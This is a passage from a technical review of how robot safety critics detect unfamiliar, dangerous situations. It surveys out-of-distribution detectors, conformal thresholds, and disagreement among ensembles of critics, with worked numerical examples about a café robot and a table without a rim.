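The theorem requires the prior to contain the true world. This assumption would be nearly harmless if the prior included every computable world, but that set is far too large to compute with. An engineer who picks a smaller set faces the same difficulty as with KWIK. If glasses never fall from rimless tables in any world in the set, an agent that is pessimistic about the set will still not anticipate the fall.

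An agent can behave badly even when its prior includes the true world. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows this for AIXI, an idealised Bayesian agent that has no mentor and whose prior covers all computable worlds. The paper constructs a "dogmatic prior" that gives high probability to a world where any departure from some arbitrary policy leads to zero reward forever. While the agent follows that policy, its observations fit this world as well as any other, so its belief never weakens. In one version, the agent remains about 91% sure that departing would lead to disaster, and it keeps to the policy as long as it expects more than a tenth of the maximum reward. A mentor can correct the belief by taking the feared action, because the reward that follows rules out the world where that action leads to disaster. If the mentor never takes that action,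 the agent gets no evidence against its belief.

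## Detecting that a state differs from the training data

Engineers rarely have a distance that tracks danger, or a set of possible worlds that is sure to include the real one, but they do have the data on which they trained the critic. They can use it to train a detector that scores how unlike the data each new input is, and have the robot stop when the score passes a threshold. Each kind of detector measures something different, and each gives a low score to some changes that matter.

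### Scoring what the agent observes

The most direct score is an estimate of probability. Kernel density estimation places a small bump $K$ of width $h$ on each of the $n$ training examples $x_i$ and adds the bumps up. If each input consists of $d$ numbers, the estimated density at a new input $x$ is

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{n h^d}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K\!\left(\frac{x-x_i}{h}\right),$$

and the score is $-\log \hat p(x)$, which is high where there are few examples nearby. The method works badly for inputs with many dimensions, such as images. For those, researchers train a generative model, a neural network that learns to give its training images as high a density as it can.

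Such a model can unexpectedly give foreign images a higher density than new images of the kind it was trained on, as Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then gave it photographs of house numbers. New photographs of animals and vehicles averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and house numbers averaged 2.389, where lower means more likely. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the difference is about 3,300 bits in favour of the house numbers. A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than clothing. Two other types of generative model had the same problem.

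An input can have a high density and still be atypical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads. That sequence is about $10^{70}$ times as probable as any particular sequence with 600 heads, yet nobody will ever see it. A detector that flags only improbable sequences would fail to flag it.

Reconstruction error doesn't require estimating a density. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. After training on familiar images only, it tends to rebuild those well and others badly, so the squared difference between an image and its reconstruction can serve as the score. But nothing in the training prevents good reconstructions of unfamiliar images. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) gives this as the method's main limitation. A network that has learned to copy edges and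 surfaces may also copy a table without a rim well. Small changes are also harder to detect than large ones. In *Beyond Penalization* (2026), a related detector caught nearly all actions altered by strong noise, but fewer as the noise got weaker.

Pixels are a crude measure of resemblance, so other detectors compare the features that a trained network computes from an input, usually in its second-to-last layer. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a feature vector $x$ lies from the training mean $\mu$, relative to the usual spread in each direction. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes that spread:

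$$z = (x-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu).$$

Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 0.1 and 10 in the training data. A shift of 1 in the first feature then adds 100 to the score, but the same shift in the second adds only 0.01.

This score fails when the network computes the same features for familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy. They then gave it pictures of dogs. The network had not needed to separate dogs from cats in training, and its features for the two overlapped almost entirely. Detectors are usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the dogs, the Mahalanobis distance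 had an AUROC of 0.537. A detector that uses the features of the clearing robot's critic could fail to notice that a rim is absent for the same reason.

### Scoring a whole transition

Scores based on likelihood, reconstruction error or feature distance can all be low when the state looks familiar but the agent's actions have new consequences, for example because a motor has weakened. Another kind of detector therefore scores the whole transition from state $s_t$ and action $a_t$ to the next state $s_{t+1}$. A widely tested example is PEDM, the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model. It consists of several networks, each of which predicts a distribution of next states. The detector draws samples $\hat s^{(m,k)}_{t+1}$ from each network $m$ and takes the smallest error:

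$$z_t = \min_{m,k}\,\big\lVert s_{t+1}-\hat s^{(m,k)}_{t+1}\big\rVert^2 .$$

A high score means that even the best guess was far off.

A transition score requires the next state, so the robot can compute it only after acting, which can be too late when the action is irreversible. On the rimless table, the glass slides as it would on a rimmed one until it reaches the edge. The first surprising transition occurs when the glass fails to stop there, leaving the robot about one decision before it tips. The score can warn earlier only if the new conditions also have some harmless effect beforehand. For example, a slippery table might make the glass slide too far on the first gentle push.

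### A new floor and a missing rim

Suppose a robot's camera takes 128-by-128-pixel images (16,384 pixels), with each pixel's brightness between 0 and 1. The robot's detector is an autoencoder whose squared error averages 0.004 per pixel on familiar images, and the alarm threshold is an average of 0.006.

The café now replaces its floor. The floor fills 8,000 pixels of the image, and the autoencoder, trained only on the old floor, reconstructs each of those pixels with an error of 0.4. This adds 0.078 to the average error, so the alarm goes off. But the tables haven't changed, and the critic's risk estimates are still correct.

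Next, the café buys a table without a rim. In the camera image, the rim was a line 2 pixels thick and 100 pixels long. Even if the autoencoder puts the missing rim back and gets all 200 pixels wrong by 0.2, this adds only 0.0005 to the score, 1/160 of what the harmless change added. The total of 0.0045 is below the threshold, so the robot pushes the glass off the table.

An engineer who knew that rims matter could give those pixels more weight. But even a perfect novelty detector would not reliably detect errors. It would still flag the new floor, although novelty alone doesn't imply an error, and it would pass the tall glass from the training set, whose risk the critic underestimates. Novelty and error do often occur together, because a network is less likely to be right where it had no training data. Novelty detectors are therefore useful, but how useful depends on which changes the robot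 meets.

### Confidence far from the data

The detector that takes the least computation is the model's own confidence. A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities, and an engineer can flag any input whose highest probability is low. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that this method fails for ReLU networks, a very common type. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions and is linear within each one. If an input is multiplied by ever larger numbers, it eventually stays in one region, where the gap between the two highest scores almost always grows without limit. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives a confidence of 88%, and a gap of 20 gives 99.9999998%.

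Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values are bounded. The theorem is compatible with the drift towards a constant output that Kang and colleagues measured, because the unfamiliar inputs they tested produced weaker signals inside the network, whereas multiplying an input by a large number strengthens them.

Confidence also detects unfamiliar inputs poorly in ordinary image classification. Li and colleagues tested 14 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. At thresholds that flagged 5% of familiar images, confidence-based scores missed over 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. Such scores missed over 90% of examples from two other datasets when used with a language model that classifies how two sentences are related.

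### Do these scores answer the right question?

Li and colleagues argue that better engineering cannot fix these failures, because none of the scores measures whether an input comes from a different distribution. Confidence measures whether the model can decide between its labels. If a photograph shows several objects, more than one label may be right, so confidence can be low even for a familiar image. Feature distance measures whether an image's features are unusual, and a dog's features may not be unusual.

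The argument against likelihood is less obvious, because likelihood at least concerns the training distribution. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input $x$ is foreign are proportional to

$$\frac{p(x\mid \text{OOD})}{p(x)},$$

where $p(x)$ is its density in the familiar distribution. The training data provide information only about the denominator. A house number may have a high density under a model of animals and vehicles and still be far more likely to come from a set of house numbers. An accurate model of the training data can therefore make a poor detector. Li and colleagues fitted a density model to image features and then degraded it by gradually replacing its learned covariances with a trivial one. Detection improved steadily as the model got worse.

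They also measured how much detection improves when the detector is tuned to one unfamiliar set of images. Selecting the feature dimensions that best separated that set from familiar images raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best dimensions for one unfamiliar set made detection worse on others.

One remedy is to include unfamiliar examples in training as a separate class. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network then put bottles and cans, which resemble cups, in the extra class, but failed to do the same with hamsters and mice, which are closer to the familiar classes. Another approach trains the model to be unsure about a wide range of outside images. This improved detection on most of the benchmarks tested, but lowered accuracy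 by over 10% on altered versions of familiar images. The clearing robot's risk estimates would therefore get worse whenever the lighting changed.

Some apparent failures come from faulty tests, a problem that *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) treats as complementary to the critique. In one test, the supposedly unfamiliar documents were memos, and a detector had an AUROC of 0.326, well below chance. But the detector's training data included memos, so it was correct to classify them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the underlying model, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

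That result makes detectors look better, but across 19 sound tests, no detector trained only on familiar data matched a classifier trained on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar data. The classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.87 to 1.00. The inputs usually contained the information needed to tell the two apart, but detectors did not learn from familiar data alone which features to use. With labelled pictures of rimless tables, a classifier would probably learn to detect the missing rim. But engineers who had such pictures, and knew what happens to glasses on those tables, could add the pictures and outcomes to the critic's training data.

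### Detection in reinforcement learning

Most of this evidence comes from single images, but in reinforcement learning the agent's actions affect what it observes next, and some faults only show up over several steps. Early tests, such as *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021), changed the physics of simple simulations or corrupted the images an agent received.

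In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) objected that the noise in such tests was independent from step to step. A smudge on a camera lens, by contrast, causes similar errors again and again. They therefore trained agents with independent noise and then, at a random moment, made each noise value depend on earlier ones. PEDM, the leading detector at the time, had an average AUROC of 0.59 when the noise affected observations and 0.57 when it affected the state itself. Their own detector, DEXTER, computes statistics over the last ten observations, such as the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. It outperformed every other detector in 30 of 32 settings.

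The result was reversed for sudden, severe changes. In a pole-balancing simulation, PEDM detected the change within 3 steps on average, while DEXTER took at least 50. Even in the scenarios with correlated noise, DEXTER's fastest average was 8 steps. At ten decisions a second, the clearing robot's arm would move 24 centimetres in those 8 steps.

Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, also score transitions, but with autoencoders that reconstruct the next state given the current one. They ran 2,000 episodes in each of four simulated environments. Half were unaltered, and the rest had randomly perturbed actions or altered physics, such as different gravity. Their detector had the highest overall AUROC of five methods in every environment, from 0.76 to 0.88. An AUROC of 0.76 means that, given one familiar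 and one unfamiliar case, the detector ranks the familiar one as more unusual about a quarter of the time.

Mittag and colleagues compared eight detectors in a simulation of a spacecraft landing on the Moon. They fitted the detectors to 30 normal episodes and then introduced nine kinds of fault, with 20 episodes for each. Every fault began a third of the way through an episode and lasted for the remaining 334 steps. The table shows the detector with the highest AUROC for each of six of these faults.

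| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | False alarms when the threshold catches 95% of faulty steps | Average steps until the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensors | Statistics over a time window | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| All movements exaggerated | PEDM | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
| Stuck engine control | Kernel density | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
| Movements gradually exaggerated | PEDM | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |
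| Delayed observations | PEDM | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |
| Movements exaggerated only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 88% | 334 |

When observations are delayed, the recorded state is from up to ten steps earlier. Each of these states is familiar, so a detector that scores states one at a time cannot detect the delay. A transition detector can, because the state no longer fits the latest action, but even PEDM had an AUROC of only 0.697.

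The last column records 334 steps for any episode without an alarm. PEDM therefore never raised the alarm in time for the last fault in the table, and rarely for most of the others. This was largely because Mittag and colleagues had set its threshold to the highest score in a separate set of normal transitions. Faulty steps often scored higher than normal ones at the same point in an episode, but still below that maximum. AUROC does not reveal this problem because it compares scores without a threshold.

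A detector can also look better than it is if its scores rise over the course of every episode. One detector, which measured how quickly similar trajectories drift apart, had an AUROC of 0.901 for distinguishing steps after the fault from steps before it. But its scores also rose late in normal episodes, and its AUROC fell to 0.539 for distinguishing faulty steps from normal steps at the same point in an episode.

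### Setting the threshold

Conformal prediction is a way to choose the threshold so that the rate of false alarms stays below a chosen level. Suppose engineers want at most 5% false alarms:

1. They collect 99 familiar cases that they did not use to train the detector.
2. They compute the detector's score for each case and sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. They calculate $\lceil (1-0.05)\times(99+1)\rceil = 95$ and use the 95th smallest score as the threshold.
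4. The robot stops when a new score is above it.

The method works because, if there are no ties, a new familiar case is equally likely to take any place when its score is ranked with the 99 others. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, which has a 5% probability. This requires all 100 cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The detector can be of any kind.

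The 5% false alarm rate is an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 scores, the actual rate would be between about 2% and 9% for nine calibration sets in ten. A lower limit requires more scores (at least 999 for 0.1%) and raises the threshold, which makes misses more likely.

Steps within an episode are usually not exchangeable, because each depends on the ones before it. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) deal with this in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, which presents a robot safety system called UNISafe. They score each recorded trajectory by a high percentile of the uncertainty along it, then apply the rule to whole trajectories.

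The guarantee doesn't limit how many unfamiliar dangers the detector misses. Suppose the threshold, the 95th smallest of the 99 familiar scores, is 2.0. The robot then stops at all rimless tables if they score 13 and at none if they score 1.3, but the familiar scores and the guarantee are the same in both cases. Even a detector that outputs random numbers would satisfy the guarantee, flagging 5% of familiar cases and missing 95% of rimless tables.

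Seo and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee "applies only to in-distribution data". They add that a model's prediction can be wrong even when the detector correctly classifies a transition as familiar.

Prashant and colleagues, by contrast, claim to guarantee the share of unfamiliar transitions that their detector catches, but they set the threshold using only transitions from the training environment. For a single autoencoder, their rule therefore fixes the share of *familiar* transitions above the threshold. It guarantees the same share for unfamiliar transitions only if their reconstruction errors tend to be at least as large as those of familiar ones. That is plausible for a large change in gravity, but it fails when an autoencoder reconstructs an unfamiliar state well.

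Engineers could limit misses by calibrating on dangerous cases instead, such as photographs of 99 rimless tables. This would work only for dangers similar to those in the photographs, and engineers can't collect examples of a danger that nobody has thought of.

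## Disagreement among separately trained safety critics

Engineers can also train five critics instead of one and have the robot stop if the five risk estimates for an action are too far apart. Unlike a novelty detector, which compares each input with the training data, this method causes no false alarm on a new café floor as long as the floor doesn't affect the estimates. But a dangerous table causes an alarm only if the critics make different mistakes about it.

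### Training an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task. The standard kind is the deep ensemble, which Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) define in *Why So Pessimistic?* as a set of networks with the same architecture, training data and objective that differ only in their random initial weights. The members may also receive the data in different random orders, as in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that replace engineering simulations. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses an ensemble of world models, explains that the method relies on members converging to the same predictions where they have data and disagreeing where they don't.

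A very simple critic shows why this can work. Let its risk estimate be $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. The input $x_1$ is 1 whenever there is a table. The input $x_2$ is $r$ if the table has a rim and 0 if it doesn't, so $r$ measures how strongly a rim shows up in the input. Each member starts with its own random weights, $a$ and $b$. Every training table has a rim and a true risk of 0.02, so training adjusts the weights until $w_1 + r w_2 = 0.02$. All members then agree about rimmed tables. For a rimless table, the usual training method (gradient descent) leaves a member with the estimate

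$$w_1 = \frac{0.02 + r^2 a - r b}{1+r^2}.$$

This still depends on the random starting weights, so the members differ. If $a$ and $b$ are independent, each with a standard deviation of 0.15, the estimates have a standard deviation of $0.15\,r/\sqrt{1+r^2}$. This standard deviation is about 0.11 if a rim shows up as strongly as the table itself ($r=1$) but only 0.005 if the rim is a faint signal ($r=1/30$), even though the danger is the same in both cases.

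Ghasemipour and colleagues derive a formula of the same form for infinitely wide networks. After one round of training, the spread at a new input $x$ is the standard deviation of

$$f_0(x) - C f_0(X),$$

where $f_0(x)$ is a member's output before training, $f_0(X)$ lists its outputs for the training inputs, and $C$ weights those inputs by their similarity to $x$. The training targets don't appear in the formula. The ensemble therefore acts as a novelty detector that uses the network's own measure of similarity. Networks of ordinary width also learn from the targets which inputs to treat as alike, but that doesn't help with the missing rim.

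### From spread to alarm

The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation of the $M$ estimates around their mean $\bar Q$:

$$\sigma(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(\hat Q_i(s,a)-\bar Q(s,a)\big)^2}.$$

Suppose the robot stops if the spread reaches 0.05 or the mean risk reaches 0.1. Three different ensembles might produce these estimates for the push at the rimless table, whose true risk is 0.95:

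| Estimates of the five critics | Mean | Spread | Does the robot stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02, 0.03, 0.02, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.024 | 0.005 | No |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.10 | Yes |
| 0.01, 0.02, 0.01, 0.25, 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.095 | Yes |

The second ensemble raises the alarm, but its mean risk alone would have stopped the robot. Measuring the spread helps only with the third ensemble, where one critic responded to the missing rim but the other four kept the mean risk too low to stop the robot.

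Engineers can also use the highest estimate. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that uses the maximum of four critics' estimates, a heuristic that makes the shield more cautious when the critics disagree. The maximum would stop the robot in the third case (0.25) but not in the first (0.03). If the first ensemble produces the same five numbers for rimmed tables, no way of combining them can reveal the danger.

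Some designs instead intervene less when the critics disagree more. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, trained an ensemble of critics to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot would stay upright. Their safety estimate is cautious because it gives more weight to the pessimistic critics. But the shield that corrects the robot's actions divides its correction by $\lVert a\rVert^2 + \sigma^2/\lambda$, where $a$ measures how strongly the action affects predicted safety, $\sigma$ is the spread of the critics' predictions, and $\lambda$ is a constant. With $\lVert a\rVert^2$ and $\lambda$ both 1, a spread of 1 halves the correction. This is meant to relax the safety constraint when the critics are uncertain, so the shield corrects least where their estimates are least reliable.

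### Why members make the same mistake

The first ensemble in the table fails because its members share an error. They can share it for several reasons.

Training data are the most basic source of shared error. If every table in the training data has a rim, five critics can all learn that tables stop glasses from sliding off. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* warns that highly correlated ensemble members produce low uncertainty estimates even when their shared prediction is inaccurate.

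The members' shared architecture and training method also make them more likely to learn the same rule. If one network learns to use the large tabletop more easily than the thin rim, a network that differs only in its starting weights probably will too. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) reports that diversity depends on the initial weights, the training algorithm and its settings, and that it seems harder to obtain in larger models.

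Robots often process camera images with a pretrained network, called an encoder, and train only a small critic on its output. If five critics share a fixed encoder that produces the same features for a table with and without a rim, each critic must give both tables the same estimate, whatever its starting weights. Training the encoder further may not solve this, because models fine-tuned from one pretrained network tend to end up with similar solutions (*Asymmetric Duos*, 2025). Ensembles that share most of their weights to save computation have a related problem. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), members of one such ensemble hardly ever disagreed about handwritten digits, altered digits or unrelated images, while separately trained networks often did.

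The last reason is specific to reinforcement learning. The Bellman equation builds a critic's training targets partly from estimates of later risk. Engineers can let each ensemble member compute its own targets or train all members on shared ones. Ghasemipour and colleagues show that sharing targets can make a cautious method optimistic. Their critics estimate future reward, and the cautious estimate is the mean of the members' estimates minus their spread. With shared targets, the method computes this cautious value at each state and passes it back to earlier states, sometimes with a negative weight.

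Suppose the initial spread is 0.1 at one state and 0.2 at the next, and the second state affects the first with a weight of −0.75. The total deduction at the first state is then $0.1 - 0.75\times 0.2 = -0.05$. Subtracting a negative number raises the estimate, so disagreement makes the agent more optimistic. With independent targets, each member passes back its own deviation, and the method measures the spread only at the end. If the deviations at the two states are unrelated, the deduction is $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.15^2} = 0.18$, and it can never be negative. Ghasemipour and colleagues simulated 1,000 small random problems, set aside those in which training could diverge, and found the optimistic error in 221. In a safety critic, the equivalent error would make the risk estimate too low.

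*Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) measures shared error with average wrong agreement, the share of comparisons between two ensemble members in which both give the same wrong answer. Five critics that all classify the rimless push as safe score 1, the worst possible value. Computing the measure requires the correct answers, so engineers can use it to test an ensemble, but the robot can't use it as an alarm.

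### Making the members differ

Independent targets are one remedy. On difficult maze tasks, Ghasemipour and colleagues found that fully separate networks with independent targets outperformed the best earlier methods by a wide margin. More efficient ensembles that shared weights did not match them. But the advantage depends on the task. According to *Towards Robust Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Uncertainty and Smoothness* (2023), earlier results show that shared targets do better on simulated movement tasks but fail in mazes, where they are too pessimistic.

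Another remedy is to train each critic on a different sample. Hou, Chen and Rui (2026), in *BCPPO*, trained five critics that each ignored a random fifth of the examples at every update. The critics' predictions still had an average correlation of 0.917. Because the method drew a new random selection each time, each critic still learned from nearly all the data. All five also shared one set of targets. For the clearing robot, even permanently separate samples would not help, because all the tables in its training data have rims.

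Engineers can also add noise or train members to differ. *Noisy Deep Ensemble* (2025) reports slightly more disagreement than another low-compute method on familiar test photographs. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* mentions "repulsive" ensembles, which keep members distinct through training that takes more compute. Adding members seems to help less. Hou and colleagues found no clear gain from using ten critics instead of five.

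Separately trained networks can differ internally even when they agree on the training data. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, notes that these differences can lead to disagreement on new inputs, and it rates deep ensembles among the best methods on standard image benchmarks. But forcing critics to differ is useful only if it changes how they respond to the feature that matters. For example, five critics that respond differently to tablecloths will disagree about the harmless green cloth but may still agree about the missing rim.

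### SEVI, an alternative to an ensemble

Shithil and Liu compared an ensemble of five critics with their own controller, SEVI, whose critic estimates its uncertainty without comparing five networks. For each action, this *evidential* critic outputs four numbers: $m$, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The first is the estimated risk on a log-odds scale, and a standard function converts it to a probability. The others determine the epistemic uncertainty:

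$$\sigma^2_{\text{epi}} = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}.$$

The ratio $\beta/(\alpha-1)$ is the expected noise in the critic's targets, and $\nu$ is the strength of the evidence for its estimate. The uncertainty shrinks as $\nu$ grows, much as the error of an average shrinks with more measurements. With $\beta=1$ and $\alpha=3$, the expected noise is 0.5. If $\nu=1$, the uncertainty is also 0.5, above the 0.45 threshold that Shithil and Liu used for one task. If $\nu=10$, it is 0.05, below the threshold.

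During training, a penalty of $|z-m|(2\nu+\alpha)$, where $z$ is the target on the log-odds scale and $m$ is the estimate, discourages high evidence when the estimate is far from the target. To test the result, Shithil and Liu trained critics on 20, 100 or 200 recordings of a robot getting stuck in one place. Critics trained on more recordings were less uncertain about new recordings from that place.

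But the penalty applies only to training examples. On a rimless table, the critic computes $\nu$ from the image, just as it does the risk. If its features ignore rims, it will output strong evidence for a low risk. All four outputs depend on the same features, so the evidential critic can make the same kind of shared mistake as an ensemble.

Shithil and Liu tested the critics on three tasks. In the first, a simulated robot pulls the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the others. In the second, it carries a nut to a peg. In the third, a real robot arm plugs in a USB connector without pressing too hard or entering forbidden areas of a motherboard. To create unfamiliar conditions, they moved the cameras and rearranged the blocks, shifted the nut and the peg, and added unfamiliar objects and cables around the USB port. The table gives the share of unsafe runs each method caught,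 followed by the share of safe runs it wrongly flagged.

| Task and conditions | Single critic | Ensemble of five | SEVI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, familiar | 77% / 7% | 86% / 5% | 92% / 6% |
| Blocks, shifted | 61% / 29% | 63% / 15% | 73% / 12% |
| Nut, familiar | 23% / 19% | 39% / 11% | 66% / 17% |
| Nut, shifted | 38% / 41% | 34% / 15% | 48% / 17% |
| USB, familiar | 58% / 19% | 82% / 25% | 82% / 14% |
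| USB, shifted | 51% / 35% | 43% / 15% | 57% / 9% |

On the USB task, the ensemble caught 82% of unsafe runs in familiar conditions and 43% under shift. SEVI's detection rate fell from 82% to 57%. Both methods also produced fewer false alarms under shift, so they flagged less in unfamiliar conditions, where an uncertainty alarm should flag more. The shift was easy to detect in the critic's own features, where the shifted runs had a Mahalanobis distance of more than 8.5 from the training average, compared with about 1.2 for familiar runs. A novelty detector would probably have flagged nearly all the shifted runs, including the safe ones.

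SEVI's uncertainty output contributed little to detection in the shifted USB runs. A version that used only estimated risk caught 54%, and the full version caught 57%. False alarms changed more, falling from 36% to 9% in the full version. If everything else stays the same, an extra reason to stop can only add alarms, so the two versions must also have differed in another way, probably in their risk thresholds.

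In the USB task, the ensemble took 8.2 milliseconds per decision and SEVI took 2.6, both fast enough for a robot that makes ten decisions a second. But the ensemble flagged unsafe runs about 1.3 seconds later on average, at 37% of the maximum episode length compared with 26% for SEVI. Shithil and Liu measured these times from the start of the episode, so we can't tell from them whether the alarms came early enough to prevent the failure.

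In a further experiment, the robot learned each task while SEVI decided when to hand over to a recovery policy. Using both risk and uncertainty led to 23.5% fewer unsafe events than risk alone and 31.1% fewer than uncertainty alone. Compared with risk alone, the reduction was 34% for the blocks, 14% for the nut and 53% for the USB connector. On the real robot, the average number of unsafe events in a three-hour session fell from 32 to 15. This is good evidence that the two signals work better together, at least with thresholds that Shithil and Liu had tuned on 50 successful and 50 failed runs of each task. An engineer who cannot allow any failures on the real robot would need another source of failed runs.

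### Whether spread predicts error

Detection rates depend on the risk estimate, the uncertainty and the thresholds together. Hou and colleagues examined the disagreement among critics separately. They had used the disagreement of five critics as a penalty while training policies for simulated walking and navigation. They then ran 15 of the trained policies for 300 episodes, or 223,607 transitions, and compared the disagreement at each step with the cost that followed.

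The spread among the critics' predictions had almost no relationship with the size of their error, with an average rank correlation of −0.030. When Hou and colleagues used the spread to pick out the worst tenth of predictions, the AUROC was 0.520, close to chance. They also added random noise to the policy's actions and tested whether the spread could distinguish the altered actions, which were never carried out, from the originals. The AUROC was 0.568, only a little better.

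The spread did much better, with an AUROC of 0.868, on steps at which the robot's observations became unusually large, which the experiment counted as costly. Only 7 of the 15 policies produced such steps. Extreme observations are the sort of novelty that makes networks' outputs diverge, so this result may not carry over to dangers that look ordinary.

Most of the transitions came from situations the policies had often been in, where large gaps in the data were unlikely, so Hou and colleagues created a gap. They trained new critics without the fifth of the data that had the largest observations, and trained control critics on the same number of transitions drawn from all the data. The spread identified the missing region with an AUROC of 0.753, compared with 0.585 for the controls. When they instead removed a region defined by a random combination of features, the AUROC rose from 0.571 to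 0.670. Missing data therefore increased disagreement, and adding noise to the controls' training targets didn't explain the effect.

Yet removing data barely improved the correlation between the critics' spread and their error. For the gap in large observations, the correlation rose by 0.003, compared with 0.128 when the critics instead learned from the costs that actually followed in each recording. This is direct evidence for the problem with shared targets, which is that five critics that learn from the same wrong target can all be wrong by the same amount. For the randomly defined gap, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

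### How early disagreement appears

In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert, 2025), critics disagreed sharply before a failure. The agent had to move a cart to various positions while balancing a pole on it. Some states made a fall inevitable, so the agent had to switch to a pretrained safety policy before reaching them. The number of falls during 500,000 steps of learning ranged from 0 to 27, depending mainly on how the safety policy's pretraining had gone.

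With the standard settings, every fall happened after the agent had switched to the safety policy, so the switch came too late. In a typical failed episode, the critics' estimates moved far apart before the fall. The switching rule didn't use this disagreement, and Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues suggest adding it. That seems worth trying, but one failed episode doesn't show how often the critics disagree just as much when nothing goes wrong.

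An earlier experiment suggests that the warning may come too late. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) first trained agents to cross small grids containing a square of lava. Averaging nine networks made the agent enter the lava less often on new grids. In one example, a single network would have moved the agent into the lava, but the average of the nine moved it elsewhere.

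In CoinRun, a video game in which the agent jumps over lava, combining five agents did not significantly reduce falls. Kenton and colleagues therefore tested whether the five agents' estimates of future reward could predict a fall, using a score $U = \alpha\mu + \beta\sigma$ that combined the estimates' mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$. For agents trained on only ten levels, including the spread improved predictions of a fall in the next step. The spread helped less in predicting falls within ten steps, or when the agents had trained on more levels.

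Once the agent is in the air, it can't avoid the lava, so the spread was most informative after the irreversible action, when asking a person for help would no longer prevent the fall. But on the grids, an agent enters the lava one step after choosing to, so a warning about that choice still comes in time.

### What the members should disagree about

An ensemble can consist of policies instead of critics, in which case the alarm depends on how much their proposed actions differ. Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two kinds of ensemble for a program that chooses the picture quality of streamed video. When the program's decisions seemed unreliable, the system switched to a simple, well-tested rule. They trained the program on one of six sets of network conditions and tested it on another, which gave 30 mismatched pairs.

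Disagreement between policies did worse than either disagreement between value estimates or a novelty detector. The system that used it performed worse on average than one that chose the quality at random. Rotman and colleagues suspect that separately trained policies can find different but equally good solutions and so disagree even in familiar conditions. The threshold then has to be high to avoid constant false alarms, so the system misses real problems. Value estimates don't have this problem if all members evaluate the same policy, because there is only one correct answer. Safety critics should also all evaluate the same policy, since the risk of an action depends on what the policy does next.

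Neither value disagreement nor novelty detection was clearly better. Value disagreement gave the best results in the most favourable cases, while novelty detection had better average and worst-case results. A novelty detector switches whenever conditions look unfamiliar. With value disagreement, the system carries on in unfamiliar conditions if the value estimates agree, which is an advantage if those estimates are correct.

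Rotman and colleagues also guarded against false alarms in two ways that would be risky for irreversible actions. They discarded the two of the five outputs furthest from the average, and they switched only after repeated signs of uncertainty. In the third ensemble at the rimless table, the first precaution would remove the single estimate of 0.25 and leave a spread of about 0.005. The second would delay the switch even when a glass has reached the edge and the robot has no time to wait.

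### How much agreement is worth

Agreement between critics is evidence against mistakes that depend on the random starting weights, but it is little evidence against mistakes that come from the data, architecture, encoder or targets they share. Hou and colleagues state that agreement "can reflect shared bias" and that disagreement can be harmless. Critics can share a bias in familiar conditions too, for example if all five underestimate the risk for the tall glass.

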